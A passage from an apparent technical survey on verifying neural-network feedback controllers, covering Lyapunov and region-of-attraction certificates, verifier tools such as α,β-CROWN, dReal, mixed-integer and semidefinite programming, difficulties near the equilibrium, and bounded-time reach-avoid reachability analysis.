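either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

If this holds, the set S of states in B with V(x) < ρ is forward invariant. Any x in S fails the first alternative, so its successor g(x) lies in B and satisfies V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, which means g(x) is also in S. By Lyapunov's theorem, every run from S then converges to the equilibrium.

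S may now touch the edges of B. In the example, a state in B has a successor outside B exactly when |0.5x + y| > 1, and V exceeds 3.25 at all such states. So the query holds with ρ = 3.25, and the certified region has an area of about 2.27, more than twice that of the ellipse.

The query ranges over a box because α,β-CROWN only accepts boxes as input. The tool can handle the query's "or" and "and". For n state variables, the formula splits into 2n + 1 clauses: one for the decrease and one for each face of the box. Each clause holds if V(x) ≥ ρ or one particular inequality is true. Branch and bound then cuts B into pieces and can verify each piece by proving either alternative. Near the corner (1, 1), a lower bound on V exceeds ρ, so the tool doesn't need the plant's equations there. Closer to the centre, it has to prove the decrease.

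The query doesn't include V(x) > 0, which designers often build into V instead. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use

V(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(0)‖² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a neural network and P is a positive definite matrix, so the second term is positive at every x other than 0. V is then positive away from 0 whatever constants training gives φ. At the equilibrium itself, both sides of the decrease condition are zero and computed bounds are never quite that tight, so in practice most methods leave out a small neighbourhood.

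A counterexample to the query shows only that this combination of V, ρ and κ fails. The controller may still be stabilising, and a different V or a smaller ρ may prove it. A counterexample to an avoid specification, by contrast, is a run of the actual loop that violates the specification.

The same idea extends to disturbances such as wind. The tutorial lets each disturbance w raise V by at most ψ(w), so that V(x_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x_k) + ψ(w_k). If ψ never exceeds v, a run with V(x_k) ≤ ρ has V(x_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + v, which is at most ρ whenever v ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 3.25, the loop can tolerate disturbances that each add at most 1.625 to V, as long as they don't push the state out of the box. This proves that runs stay in the region, but not that they converge while the wind keeps blowing.

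### Continuous time

In continuous time, the decrease condition bounds the rate of change of V along a run instead of comparing V at the current and next states. By the chain rule, this rate is V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), where ∇V is the vector of slopes of V in each coordinate. The condition becomes V̇(x) ≤ −κV(x), which implies V(x(t)) ≤ e^{−κt} V(x_0).

Keeping the run inside the box takes a new argument, because there is no g(x) to test. A run that moves smoothly can only leave a box by crossing one of its faces, so it is enough to check the direction of motion there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, prove the following for two levels 0 < c_1 < c_2. Suppose that

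- V̇(x) < 0 wherever x is in B and V(x) is between c_1 and c_2;
- the velocity points strictly into the box wherever x is on the boundary of B and V(x) ≤ c_2.

Then runs that start in B with V ≤ c_2 stay in that set and reach the smaller set V ≤ c_1 in finite time. On the face where coordinate x_i is at its upper limit, the vector field points inwards when ẋ_i < 0, so each face adds one inequality.

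A continuous version of the previous example is ẋ = −x + 2y, ẏ = −y, with the same V. V̇ ≤ −V everywhere. On the right-hand face, where x = 1, ẋ equals 2y − 1, which is negative only when y < 0.5. Since V(1, 0.5) = 3.25, any c_2 below 3.25 works. The run from (0.9, 0.9) starts outside the certified set and leaves the box, with x reaching 1.09 after 0.5 time units, even though V falls throughout.

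The example also shows why textbooks require the certified sublevel set to be compact, which in an open domain means that it must not reach the edge. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos state this requirement, but their later theorem on the largest certified region omits it. If the domain is the interior of B, the theorem as written would certify the whole domain, including (0.9, 0.9). Anyone who uses the theorem has to check compactness separately.

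Continuous-time conditions are also harder to compute with. V must be differentiable, so designers use smooth activations such as tanh instead of ReLU. A verifier has to bound the slopes of V as well as its values. α,β-CROWN does this by adding the derivative calculation to the function it bounds, just as training software computes gradients. The products in ∇V · f then cause much of the looseness in the bounds. When two factors each range over [−1, 1], the best linear lower bound on their product can be off by 1 at the centre. Halving both ranges cuts that error to a quarter but multiplies the number of pieces to check. Li and colleagues reduced the looseness somewhat by deriving new linear bounds for the bell-shaped derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid function.

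### What can check the inequality?

Most early work on neural Lyapunov functions in continuous time used the SMT solver dReal. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, explain that dReal combines interval arithmetic with branch and bound. If a piece of the state space becomes narrower than a set precision and dReal still can't settle whether the Lyapunov conditions hold there, it returns the piece as a violation. This can be a false alarm, so Hu and colleagues sample states around the piece to check whether any violates the conditions.

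dReal accepts sines, exponentials and tanh, but only over a bounded domain. Z3 can reason about unbounded spaces, but its guarantees cover polynomial systems only. With sines or tanh, Hu and colleagues note, verification over the whole space is undecidable. Because interval bounds are loose, dReal needs many small pieces, and it becomes slow beyond two state variables.

**Mixed-integer programming.** Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, turned the check into an optimisation problem for the case where V and the controller are both ReLU networks. Suppose a neuron's input z lies in [L, U], with L < 0 < U. A binary variable a records whether the neuron is active, and the output z' satisfies

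z' ≥ 0, z' ≥ z, z' ≤ Ua, z' ≤ z − L(1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force z' = z, and if a = 0, they force z' = 0, so the encoding is exact. The solver searches for a state at which V does not decrease by a required margin. If no such state exists, the decrease is proved. The network for V appears twice in the problem, once for the current state and once for the next, so each of its neurons can need two binary variables.

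The plant is not a ReLU network, so Wu and colleagues enclose its equations between piecewise-linear bounds. They assume only that the plant is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast its output can change with its input, whereas an earlier method required the plant model to be a neural network. They report the first automated proofs of stability for a cart-pole and for a planar model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. But the number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the solver was the bottleneck in training, so they called it only after a less computationally demanding search for counterexamples found none.

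**Semidefinite programming.** This approach can search for V and prove the inequality at the same time. It replaces each neuron with quadratic constraints on its input and output. Take the loop x_{k+1} = x_k − tanh(x_k) and write y = tanh(x). The output y always lies between 0 and x, so y(x − y) ≥ 0. With V(x) = x²,

V(x) − V(x − y) = 2xy − y² = 2·y(x − y) + y².

The right-hand side is a positive multiple of the constraint plus a square, so V cannot increase. V strictly decreases unless y = 0, which happens only at x = 0. This proves convergence from every starting state, which a query over a box cannot do. In larger problems, V has unknown coefficients and every neuron adds constraints. The solver then finds both these coefficients and the multipliers, such as the 2 in this example.

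The proof must cover every function that satisfies the constraint, so it fails if any of them gives a loop that doesn't converge. The loop x_{k+1} = x_k − 2tanh(x_k) also converges from every starting point. But y = x satisfies the same constraint as y = tanh(x) and gives x_{k+1} = −x_k, which never converges, so no V can prove convergence from this constraint alone. Researchers therefore add tighter constraints, for instance on the slopes of the activation. Detailleur and colleagues describe ReLU exactly by requiring y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The function tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so they propose a substitute activation of similar shape that does.

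Their method requires a polynomial plant. They cite earlier results in which this kind of exact description scaled to large networks. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, are less optimistic about the broader family of quadratic-constraint methods. They say that the matrix problems require heavy computation when there are many neurons, that the solvers have numerical problems, and that the resulting regions tend to be small. Detailleur and colleagues also point out that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even if the controller has a single neuron.

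**Bound propagation.** α,β-CROWN requires a box, a candidate V and functions built from operations it supports. These include the usual activations, products and trigonometric functions, so the plant doesn't have to be polynomial and the network doesn't have to use ReLUs. α,β-CROWN's linear bounds are usually tighter than dReal's intervals, so it splits the box into fewer pieces. Large networks are less of a problem for it than for mixed-integer programming, but the number of pieces still grows quickly with the number of state variables.

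Li and colleagues timed both tools on the continuous-time condition. On six problems with two state variables, dReal took between 114 seconds and almost 11 hours, while α,β-CROWN took at most 4 seconds and was 30 to about 10,000 times faster. For a cart-pole, which has four state variables, dReal returned no answer and α,β-CROWN took 21 hours. The comparison comes from developers of α,β-CROWN and gives one example time per system, but neither fact can explain a gap this large.

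Part of the saving comes from how Li and colleagues choose the levels c_1 and c_2. Earlier methods found the best level by bisection, with a complete verification run for every guess. Li and colleagues adjust the levels during a single run. When the search finds a counterexample near the outer level, they lower c_2 to exclude it, and when it finds one near the inner level, they raise c_1. Each adjustment shrinks the set of states the condition covers, so every piece the tool has already verified stays verified.

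### Finding V and the controller together

For a linear plant with a linear controller, a formula gives V. For a neural controller, designers usually train a second network to serve as V, at the same time as the controller. The most common procedure is counterexample-guided training:

1. Sample states and train both networks to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions at those states.
2. Search for new states that violate the conditions, usually by projected gradient descent.
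3. Add these states to the training data and repeat.
4. When the search finds nothing, run a sound verifier. If it finds a counterexample, return to training.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) set this pattern, with dReal as the verifier. V was a neural network, but according to Wu and colleagues the controllers were linear. Li and colleagues also traced a flaw in one example to the published code. The vehicle needs a nonzero steering command to stay on the path, but the controller in the code had no constant term. It therefore output zero when the vehicle was exactly on the path, so the supposed equilibrium was not an equilibrium. Later designs avoid this by construction. For example, Hu and colleagues subtract the network's output at the origin so that the controller's command there is exactly zero, as their plant requires.

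Wu and colleagues reported larger regions than these early methods, and running times up to ten times shorter, on an inverted pendulum and a path-following vehicle. In *Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang and colleagues replaced the older solvers with α,β-CROWN and allowed the certified region to touch the edges of the training box. Their method still needed a good starting point from reinforcement learning or a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a linearised plant. It also kept the training box fixed, so the designer had to guess how large the region of attraction would be.

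**Certified training** addresses another weakness of training on counterexamples, which is that a network can satisfy the conditions everywhere and still have bounds too loose for the verifier to prove it. Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) put the verifier's bounds into the training objective. They divide the box into pieces, compute a guaranteed lower bound on the safety margin over each piece, and penalise every piece whose bound is negative. Training can adjust the linear bounds because they are differentiable functions of the network's constants. If training cannot make the bound positive on some piece, they cut that piece in two. A loss based on samples can miss a violation in a narrow band between sample points, but such a violation always makes the bound negative on the piece that contains it. The α,β-CROWN tutorial reports that a planar quadrotor controller produced by certified training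 took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

**Zubov's equation** helps with the choice of training data. An ordinary Lyapunov function proves convergence from some region, which may be far smaller than the true region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes a special function W whose value is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. One way to construct it is

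W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖^p dt),

where the integral runs over the whole future of the run that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. Runs that converge quickly enough accumulate a finite total distance from the equilibrium, so W < 1. For runs that never converge, the total is infinite and W = 1. Differentiating W along a run gives a partial differential equation,

∇W(x) · f(x, π(x)) = −a(1 − W(x)²)‖x‖^p.

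For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ converges to 0 from every start between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral equals −½ ln(1 − x²), and the formula simplifies to W(x) = x²/(2 − x²). This function is 0 at the equilibrium, rises to 1 at x = ±1, and satisfies the equation exactly. The boundary of the region of attraction is where W reaches 1, so it doesn't need to be known in advance.

Li and colleagues train the network V to approximate such a W while the controller is still changing. Half of each training batch comes from the current estimate of the region, and the other half from states where V is close to 1, near or beyond its edge. They use both because training only on states from outside would shrink the estimated region towards the equilibrium, and training only on states from inside would do nothing to enlarge it. Sampling the training box at random fails because the region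 can be a tiny part of it, and for the cart-pole it filled less than 1 per cent of the final box.

Computing the full integral would require simulating every run until it converges. Instead, the training procedure simulates a short stretch and uses the network's value at the end of it in place of the rest of the integral, much as reinforcement learning estimates long-term rewards. Even a stretch of 0.01 seconds helped. The procedure also periodically simulates runs from the current region and enlarges the training box to contain the ones that converge. For a pendulum with a weak motor, the limit on the angle grew from 1 radian to 27.6 radians, which is more than four full turns because angles a full turn apart are separate angles in the model.

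A second stage trains on counterexamples. On the cart-pole, neither counterexample training alone nor the full procedure with random sampling produced a working controller. With the first stage alone, all sampled runs converged in every trial, but gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition. Both stages together gave a formal proof in every trial.

### How large a system can researchers certify?

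The table shows Li and colleagues' results for the systems on which they report verification times. Volumes are averages over training runs, and their units differ between rows. The best earlier result in each row comes from Wu, Yang or Shi and their respective colleagues.

| System | State variables | Best earlier region | New region | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
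| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20 | 58 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 24 | 122 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 15 | 74 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million, not proved | not reported | 209,504 s, for a weaker claim |

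According to the paper's abstract, the new regions are at least 5 times larger than the earlier ones, but the table gives factors between 2.3 and 6 for the systems with two state variables. The factor for the cart-pole is about 330, but the earlier value of 0.93 comes from a method that succeeded in only one of five attempts. The comparison also mixes two kinds of proof. The earlier methods certify discrete-time loops, whereas the new one assumes the controller acts continuously, without holding its output constant between updates as a real computer does.

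The cart-pole is the largest system in the table with a full proof that runs approach the equilibrium. Training took about two hours, and verification took about ten times as long.

For the planar quadrotor, the verifier proved only that runs starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leave it. This requires V to decrease in the thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, because a run must cross it to leave the set. Even that proof took 58 hours, and it doesn't show that any run converges. The claim for the full region is supported only by a gradient search that found no violations, as are the claims for two other systems with six state variables, a vertical take-off aircraft and a ducted fan. For a three-dimensional quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, the search still found violations after long training. Li and colleagues sampled more than a million runs of that quadrotor, and all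 of them converged.

All of these results assume that the plant's equations are known. Hu and colleagues drop this assumption by estimating the plant from recorded data. They assume that ẋ = A Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of candidate terms, such as products and sines, and A is an unknown matrix. With enough varied, noise-free measurements, linear algebra gives A exactly. For noisy measurements, they require the decrease to hold for every matrix consistent with the data. The proof applies to the real plant only if Z contains all the terms in its true equations. The guarantee is also weaker close to the equilibrium, because there they estimate a bound on the curvature of the closed-loop equations from dense samples instead of proving it.

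## Why do verifiers struggle at the equilibrium itself, and what do they prove instead?

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, and a run that starts there never moves, so the decrease in V is also zero there. Close to the equilibrium, both V and its decrease are positive but tiny. A verifier's bounds have some error, and near enough to the equilibrium, any fixed error is larger than the decrease the verifier has to prove, however well the controller works.

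### The vanishing margin

System A shows the problem. It halves its state at every step, so with V(x) = |x|, the decrease at x is |x| − |0.5x| = 0.5|x|. Suppose a verifier applies plain interval bounds on a box [a, b] with a > 0. The current value of V lies in [a, b] and the next value in [0.5a, 0.5b]. Interval arithmetic ignores that both values depend on the same x, so it compares the largest possible next value, 0.5b, with the smallest possible current value, a. The proof succeeds only if b < 2a.

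The far edge of each box must therefore be less than twice as far from 0 as its near edge. Covering [0.001, 1] takes at least 10 boxes, because 2⁹ is only 512. If the inner edge moves to 10⁻⁶, the verifier needs 20 boxes, and for 10⁻⁹ it needs 30. The number grows without limit as the inner edge approaches 0, and a box that contains 0 always fails. (This calculation uses the simplified formula 0.5x for the next state. If the intervals pass through the controller's two neurons instead, the condition tightens to b < 1.5a, and [0.001, 1] takes 18 boxes.)

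Checking thirty boxes takes little computation, but no finite number of boxes reaches 0. Real tools also have errors that don't shrink with the box, such as those from rounding or a solver's precision setting. With a fixed error of 10⁻⁶, the proof fails wherever |x| is below 2 × 10⁻⁶, however small the boxes are.

Linear bounds do better on System A because they are exact once the verifier cuts the box at 0. The verifier can then prove that V changes by −0.5x on [0, b], so V never rises there. But most plants are nonlinear, and linear bounds leave a gap on those. A quadratic V can cause the same problem even when the plant is linear. For example, if ẋ = −x + y, ẏ = −y and V = (x² + y²)/2, then V̇ = −x² + xy − y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. On the box where x and y both lie in [0, b], the best linear bounds on the three terms add up to an upper bound of b²/8. Halving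 b cuts this bound to a quarter, but it stays positive for every b > 0.

The violation is real when training puts the minimum of V slightly off the equilibrium, because V must then rise on the last part of some runs. With V(x) = |x − 0.01|, for example, V rises from 0 to 0.005 as System A moves from 0.01 to 0.005. In *Two-Stage Learning*, Li and colleagues use a V that need not be zero at the equilibrium and regard counterexamples nearby as unavoidable.

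### Leaving out a ball

The simplest remedy is to check the Lyapunov conditions only at distance ε or more from the equilibrium, as *Neural Lyapunov Control* did. If V falls by at least a fixed amount per step there, and runs can't leave the region the verifier checked, every run enters the ball of radius ε, but the check doesn't cover what happens after that. Suppose System A's controller had a narrow spike that sent the state from 0.0005 to 5. A check that left out the ball of radius 0.001 would still succeed, even though the run from 0.512 would reach 0.0005 after ten steps and then jump to 5.

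Wu and colleagues rule this out by limiting how far the system can move in one step. They assume that the plant, the controller and V are all Lipschitz continuous, and that the controller's command at the equilibrium is nearly right. If V falls by at least ζ per step outside the ball, a run from x_0 enters the ball after at most about V(x_0)/ζ steps. It may leave again, but it returns infinitely often and stays in the set V ≤ cε, provided this set fits inside the certified set. The constant c depends on how steep the three functions are, so it can be large for a steep network.

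Their theorem also guarantees that runs end up arbitrarily close to the equilibrium if ε is small enough, provided the conditions still hold at that smaller ε. Any actual proof covers only one value of ε. In their experiments ε was 0.1, which is almost six degrees for the pendulum's angle. For the cart-pole, they note that the ball fills only 0.01 per cent of the region they searched. But the ball's volume is 0.0016, about 8 per cent of the certified region's average volume of 0.021.

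### Leaving out a sublevel set

The continuous-time theorem from the previous section, with its two levels c_1 < c_2, leaves a sublevel set of V unchecked instead of a ball. The α,β-CROWN tutorial's version requires V̇(x) ≤ −κV(x) between the levels, for some κ > 0. Every run that starts in the box with V ≤ c_2 then enters the smaller set V ≤ c_1 by time ln(c_2/c_1)/κ. With κ = 0.1, c_2 = 1 and c_1 = 0.01, that is about 46 time units. The run then stays in the smaller set because V falls just outside it. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee inside the unchecked set as well, which is its advantage over leaving out an arbitrary ball.

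The deadline requires the constant κ. *Two-Stage Learning* requires only V̇ < 0 where V is above c_1 and at most c_2. The system ẋ = x − x³ satisfies this with V = x², c_1 = 1 and c_2 = 4, but the trajectory from x = 2 approaches 1 without ever reaching it. The paper's claim of entry in finite time is therefore slightly too strong. Also requiring V̇ < 0 where V = c_1 fixes it.

The theorem proves practical stability, which means that runs enter a small set around the equilibrium and stay there, but may not converge to the equilibrium itself. In the terms of the second section, this is a reach-avoid-stay specification. The target is the inner set, the unsafe set is everything outside the outer set, and all runs share a deadline.

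Papers often report it as stability. The α,β-CROWN tutorial presents the query as stability verification. In it, Li and colleagues argue that the inner set is small in practice, so the theorem "essentially proves" that the outer set lies in the region of attraction. Wu and colleagues also call their certified set a region of attraction, but they say they do so for simplicity and list the caveats.

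A plant and controller can satisfy the theorem even though the equilibrium is unstable. One example is the plant ẋ = −x + u with the controller u = 0.02 tanh(100x) and V = x². Here V̇ ≤ −V wherever |x| ≥ 0.04, so the theorem applies with κ = 1, c_1 = 0.0016 and c_2 = 1, and every run from [−1, 1] is within 0.04 of the origin after 6.5 time units. But near 0 the controller adds about 2x to ẋ, which outweighs the −x that pulls the state back. A run that starts close to 0, but not exactly at it, therefore moves away and settles at about 0.019 or −0.019, depending on which side it started.

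### Proving the neighbourhood separately

One can recover true asymptotic stability by proving convergence near the equilibrium by hand and using the verifier for the rest. Near 0, a smooth closed loop is ẋ = Ax + g(x), where A is its linearisation and g(x) shrinks at least as fast as ‖x‖². If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, there is a positive definite matrix P_1 with AᵀP_1 + P_1A = −I, and xᵀP_1x is a Lyapunov function for the linear part.

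Bechihi and Kapnopoulos build their V, a network term plus a quadratic term, so that its total quadratic part is αxᵀP_1x. This gives

V̇(x) = −α‖x‖² + ρ(x),

where the remainder ρ(x) shrinks faster than ‖x‖². From bounds on the curvature of the plant and the network, one gets a constant C with |ρ(x)| ≤ C‖x‖³. Hence V̇ is negative whenever 0 < ‖x‖ < α/C. The margin still vanishes at the equilibrium, but after division by ‖x‖² it stays close to α.

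If dReal then proves the decrease outside this ball, the result is full asymptotic stability. The method requires the closed loop to be twice continuously differentiable with a stable linearisation. That excludes ẋ = −x³, which converges but has A = 0, and most ReLU controllers with a kink at the equilibrium. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables and no controller. They left out a ball of radius 10⁻⁴ but did not report a computed value for the safe radius, which must be at least that large for the proof to hold.

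The local proof can also use a different function from the one the verifier checked. If the inner set V ≤ c_1 lies inside a region where a quadratic Lyapunov function proves convergence, runs enter the inner set and then converge. In the tanh example, A = −1 + 2 = 1, so the local proof correctly fails.

### Conditions that hold by construction

Designers can build in some conditions so that they hold whatever parameters training produces. Wu and colleagues subtract V(0) from the trained function, which makes V zero at the equilibrium. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use a quadratic term that makes V positive everywhere except the equilibrium. In *Two-Stage Learning*, the controller's formula guarantees that its command at the equilibrium keeps the plant still.

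These conditions hold by algebra, so the verifier doesn't need to check them. It must still check the decrease condition, which depends on the plant. Subtracting V(0) alone doesn't ensure positivity. For instance, |x − 0.01| − 0.01 is zero at 0 but negative at 0.005.

### Numerical tolerances

Another remedy is to let the decrease condition fail by a small amount. An example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial sets κ = 0.1 and checks that

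V(g(x)) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

At the equilibrium the left-hand side is zero, so the inequality now holds there with a margin. It guarantees a decrease only while V is at least 10⁻⁵. As long as runs remain where the verifier checked the inequality, they approach the set V ≤ 10⁻⁵ and may keep moving inside it. If V = ‖x‖², that set has a radius of about 0.003, so even a very small tolerance in V can allow a noticeable distance from the equilibrium.

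A decrease condition with a tolerance but no κ proves almost nothing. The tutorial introduces tolerances with the simplified condition V(g(x)) − V(x) < ε. If V = |x| and ε = 10⁻⁶, the loop x_{k+1} = x_k + 5 × 10⁻⁷ satisfies this condition yet drifts from 0 to 1 in two million steps.

### Numerically robust proof rules

Numerically robust proof rules replace stability with a weaker property that a solver with small numerical errors can prove. Ordinary stability requires that, for every tolerance, however small, runs that start close enough to the equilibrium stay within that tolerance of it. ε-stability requires this only for tolerances of at least a chosen ε, so a run may oscillate inside the ball of radius ε. A run that stays within ε also stays within every larger tolerance, so it is enough to prove the property for ε. ε-stability is therefore an avoid specification, except that the prover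 may choose how small the initial set is.

An ε-Lyapunov function proves it in continuous time. For some smaller radius ε′ < ε and some positive constants α, β and γ with β < α, it must satisfy three conditions:

- V ≥ α outside the ball of radius ε.
- V ≤ β inside the ball of radius ε′.
- V̇ ≤ −γ outside the ball of radius ε′.

A run that starts in the inner ball has V ≤ β. For it to leave the outer ball, V would have to rise to α through states where V decreases, which is impossible. So the rule proves that the run stays in the outer ball and returns to the inner ball whenever it leaves, but not that it converges to the equilibrium.

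dReal raises false alarms only for formulas that a perturbation of size δ would make false, and the ordinary Lyapunov condition is such a formula at every δ. The conditions for an ε-Lyapunov function each have a margin, so dReal is guaranteed to confirm such a function once δ is small enough.

The required precision can be extreme, because a quadratic V is only about ε² at distance ε from the equilibrium. In two examples without neural networks, dReal confirmed the conditions for the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator at ε = 10⁻¹² with a polynomial V, and a proof for a pendulum used δ = 10⁻⁵⁰.

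### When does the difference matter?

For many machines, practical stability is enough. A drone whose position sensor is accurate to a centimetre cannot hold its position to a micrometre, so a proof of exact convergence would describe a model more precise than the drone. Convergence is also unnecessary when a second controller takes over, as long as the inner set lies inside the region where that controller works.

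But the size of the inner set matters. The competition's cart-pole benchmark requires the angle to stay within ±0.001, which a proof that leaves out a ball of radius 0.1 cannot establish. Small oscillations that never die out can also wear down a motor. And if c_1 is almost as large as c_2, as in the planar quadrotor proof of the previous section, the theorem guarantees little beyond runs staying in the set.

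A proof that leaves out the neighbourhood of the equilibrium can also miss an error at the equilibrium itself. Li and colleagues tested published controllers by Wang and Fazlyab and found that none gave the right command at the claimed equilibrium. For the double integrator, a mass that the controller pushes along a line, the command at rest should be 0 but was 0.3733, more than a third of the limit of 1 they set for this system. A mass at rest at the origin therefore starts to move. A practical-stability proof could still be valid for such a controller, but a claim that runs converge to the origin is false.

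### Why a reach-avoid claim with a margin has no such point

In System B, every run clears the obstacle by at least 0.4, so any bounds on the vehicle's lateral position with an error below 0.4 prove that it avoids the obstacle. The error doesn't have to shrink to zero at any state. If the obstacle's edge were at exactly 1.4, the margin would be zero, but an engineer could usually fix that by relaxing the requirement slightly. Asymptotic stability, however, has a zero margin for every plant and every controller.

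Small changes to the equations show the same difference. If we add 0.001 to the right side of ẋ = −x, the equilibrium moves from the origin to 0.001, and runs settle there. An arbitrarily small change can therefore destroy asymptotic stability of the origin, so a method that allows for a fixed error in the equations cannot prove it. After the same change, runs still enter the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 and stay there. System B's clearance also still holds if the disturbance moves the vehicle by less than 0.4 in total.

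Barrier certificates, which prove avoid specifications, can have a similar weakness at points where a run may touch the certificate's level set. The robust version requires the certificate to fall at a definite rate at a slightly stricter level. This condition is stronger, but it still proves the original avoid claim, while the robust rule for Lyapunov functions proves a weaker claim than stability.

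Logicians have generalized this point to systems that mix differential equations with discrete switching, such as a plant under a digital controller. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) shows that a formal proof of safety exists whenever the system has an invariant whose conditions hold robustly, meaning roughly that they still hold under small perturbations. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) proves completeness for robust claims that a system reaches a set. Neither result guarantees a short proof, so a verifier can still fail on a reach-avoid problem with many state variables or a long time span.

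## How is a reach-avoid specification proved over a fixed time span?

Whether a reach-avoid specification holds over a fixed time span depends only on where the system can be during that span, whereas a Lyapunov function has to cover all future steps. The standard proof method is forward reachability, which works like a simulation that moves a whole set of states instead of a single state. It doesn't need an equilibrium or a certificate. Its main difficulty is that the computed set tends to grow much larger than the set of states the system can actually reach.

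Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every loop with a ReLU controller whether it ever reaches a given set, as Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. They build a network that carries out one instruction of a very simple computer, and a plant that only passes the network's output back as the next state. Running the loop therefore runs the computer's program, and the loop reaches the target exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The result holds even when the network has only three inputs and three outputs and the loop starts from a single known state. With a limit of T steps, the same question is trivial, because one can check whether the loop reaches the set by running it for T steps.

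A reach-avoid specification is hard to prove even over a fixed time span, because there are infinitely many starting states and the plant moves in continuous time. Claviere, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that this bounded problem is undecidable for nonlinear plants. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every state the runs can reach.

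### One control period at a time

For a loop in which a computer samples the state and holds each command until the next sample, the procedure is:

1. Start with an enclosure of the possible states at the current sample.
2. Bound the commands that the controller can give for those states.
3. With the command held fixed, enclose the plant's motion over the whole control period, and also its state at the next sample.
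4. Return to step 2 with the enclosure at the next sample, until the time limit.

The avoid part holds if no enclosure of the states over a whole sampling period intersects the unsafe set. Checking only the sampling times would miss a vehicle that clips an obstacle between two samples. If an enclosure partly overlaps the unsafe set, the check is inconclusive, because the system may never actually reach the states in the overlap. The reach part holds if the enclosure at some time lies entirely inside the target.

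Step 3 must bound the solution of a differential equation without solving it. One way is to guess a box that contains the solution and then confirm the guess. For example, suppose ẋ = −x starts in [0.9, 1] and runs for 0.1 time units, and the guess is that the state stays in [0.8, 1]. Inside this box the rate is between −1 and −0.8, so the state falls by at most 0.1 and never rises. The state therefore cannot leave the box in that time, which confirms the guess. The true range is about [0.814, 1].

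The test for the reach part is stricter than the specification, since it requires all runs to be in the target at the same moment. If some runs leave the target before others arrive, the test fails even though every run satisfies the specification. Cutting the starting set into pieces helps, because each piece can have its own arrival time. Claviere and colleagues also stop following a piece once all its runs are inside the target.

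### How the error grows

System A, which halves its state at every step, shows what can go wrong. Let it start in [0.8, 1], with the target [−0.1, 0.1]. Suppose a tool bounds x and u separately and then adds the two intervals:

| Step | True set | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.8, 1] | [0.8, 1] |
| 1 | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.6] |
| 2 | [0.2, 0.25] | [0, 0.45] |
| 3 | [0.1, 0.125] | [−0.225, 0.45] |
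| 4 | [0.05, 0.0625] | [−0.45, 0.5625] |

In the first step, the tool adds the smallest x, 0.8, to the smallest u, −0.5, although the two never occur together. The true set halves in width at each step, while the computed set becomes 50% wider. After four steps, all runs are in the target, but the computed set is five times as wide as the target.

The feedback causes this. With u = −kx, for k between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the true width by 1 − k but the computed width by 1 + k, so the intervals grow faster when the controller corrects errors more strongly. In System B, the vehicle that passes an obstacle, the sideways command depends only on the forward position, which is known exactly, so plain intervals give the correct final range of [1.4, 1.8].

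Branch and bound can make the interval proof for System A succeed. Splitting the starting interval into fourteen equal pieces is enough, because each piece is narrow enough to fit in the target even after four steps of growth. However, the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Linear bounds fix this problem by keeping u as a formula in x. On [0.8, 1] the controller's first neuron is always active and its second never is, so the linear bounds on both are exact. They give u = −0.5x, so x + u = 0.5x, with range [0.4, 0.5]. The later sets are also positive, so every step halves the set's endpoints. The fourth step gives [0.05, 0.0625], which proves the specification without splitting the initial set.

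With more than one state variable, a tool can still lose information between steps if it puts an axis-aligned box around each result. For example, a plant might rotate the state by 45 degrees per step, starting from an axis-aligned square centred on the origin. The smallest box that contains the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original, and the tool then rotates that larger box. After eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is back where it started.

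The alternative applies linear bounds once to a calculation that contains T copies of the loop. This keeps the dependence on the starting state throughout, and it is exact for the rotating square. It takes more computation, because tight bounds on a neuron in the last copy require a pass back through all the earlier copies. Chaudhury and colleagues use the faster step-by-step version because they repeat the calculation at every training step.

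### Zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

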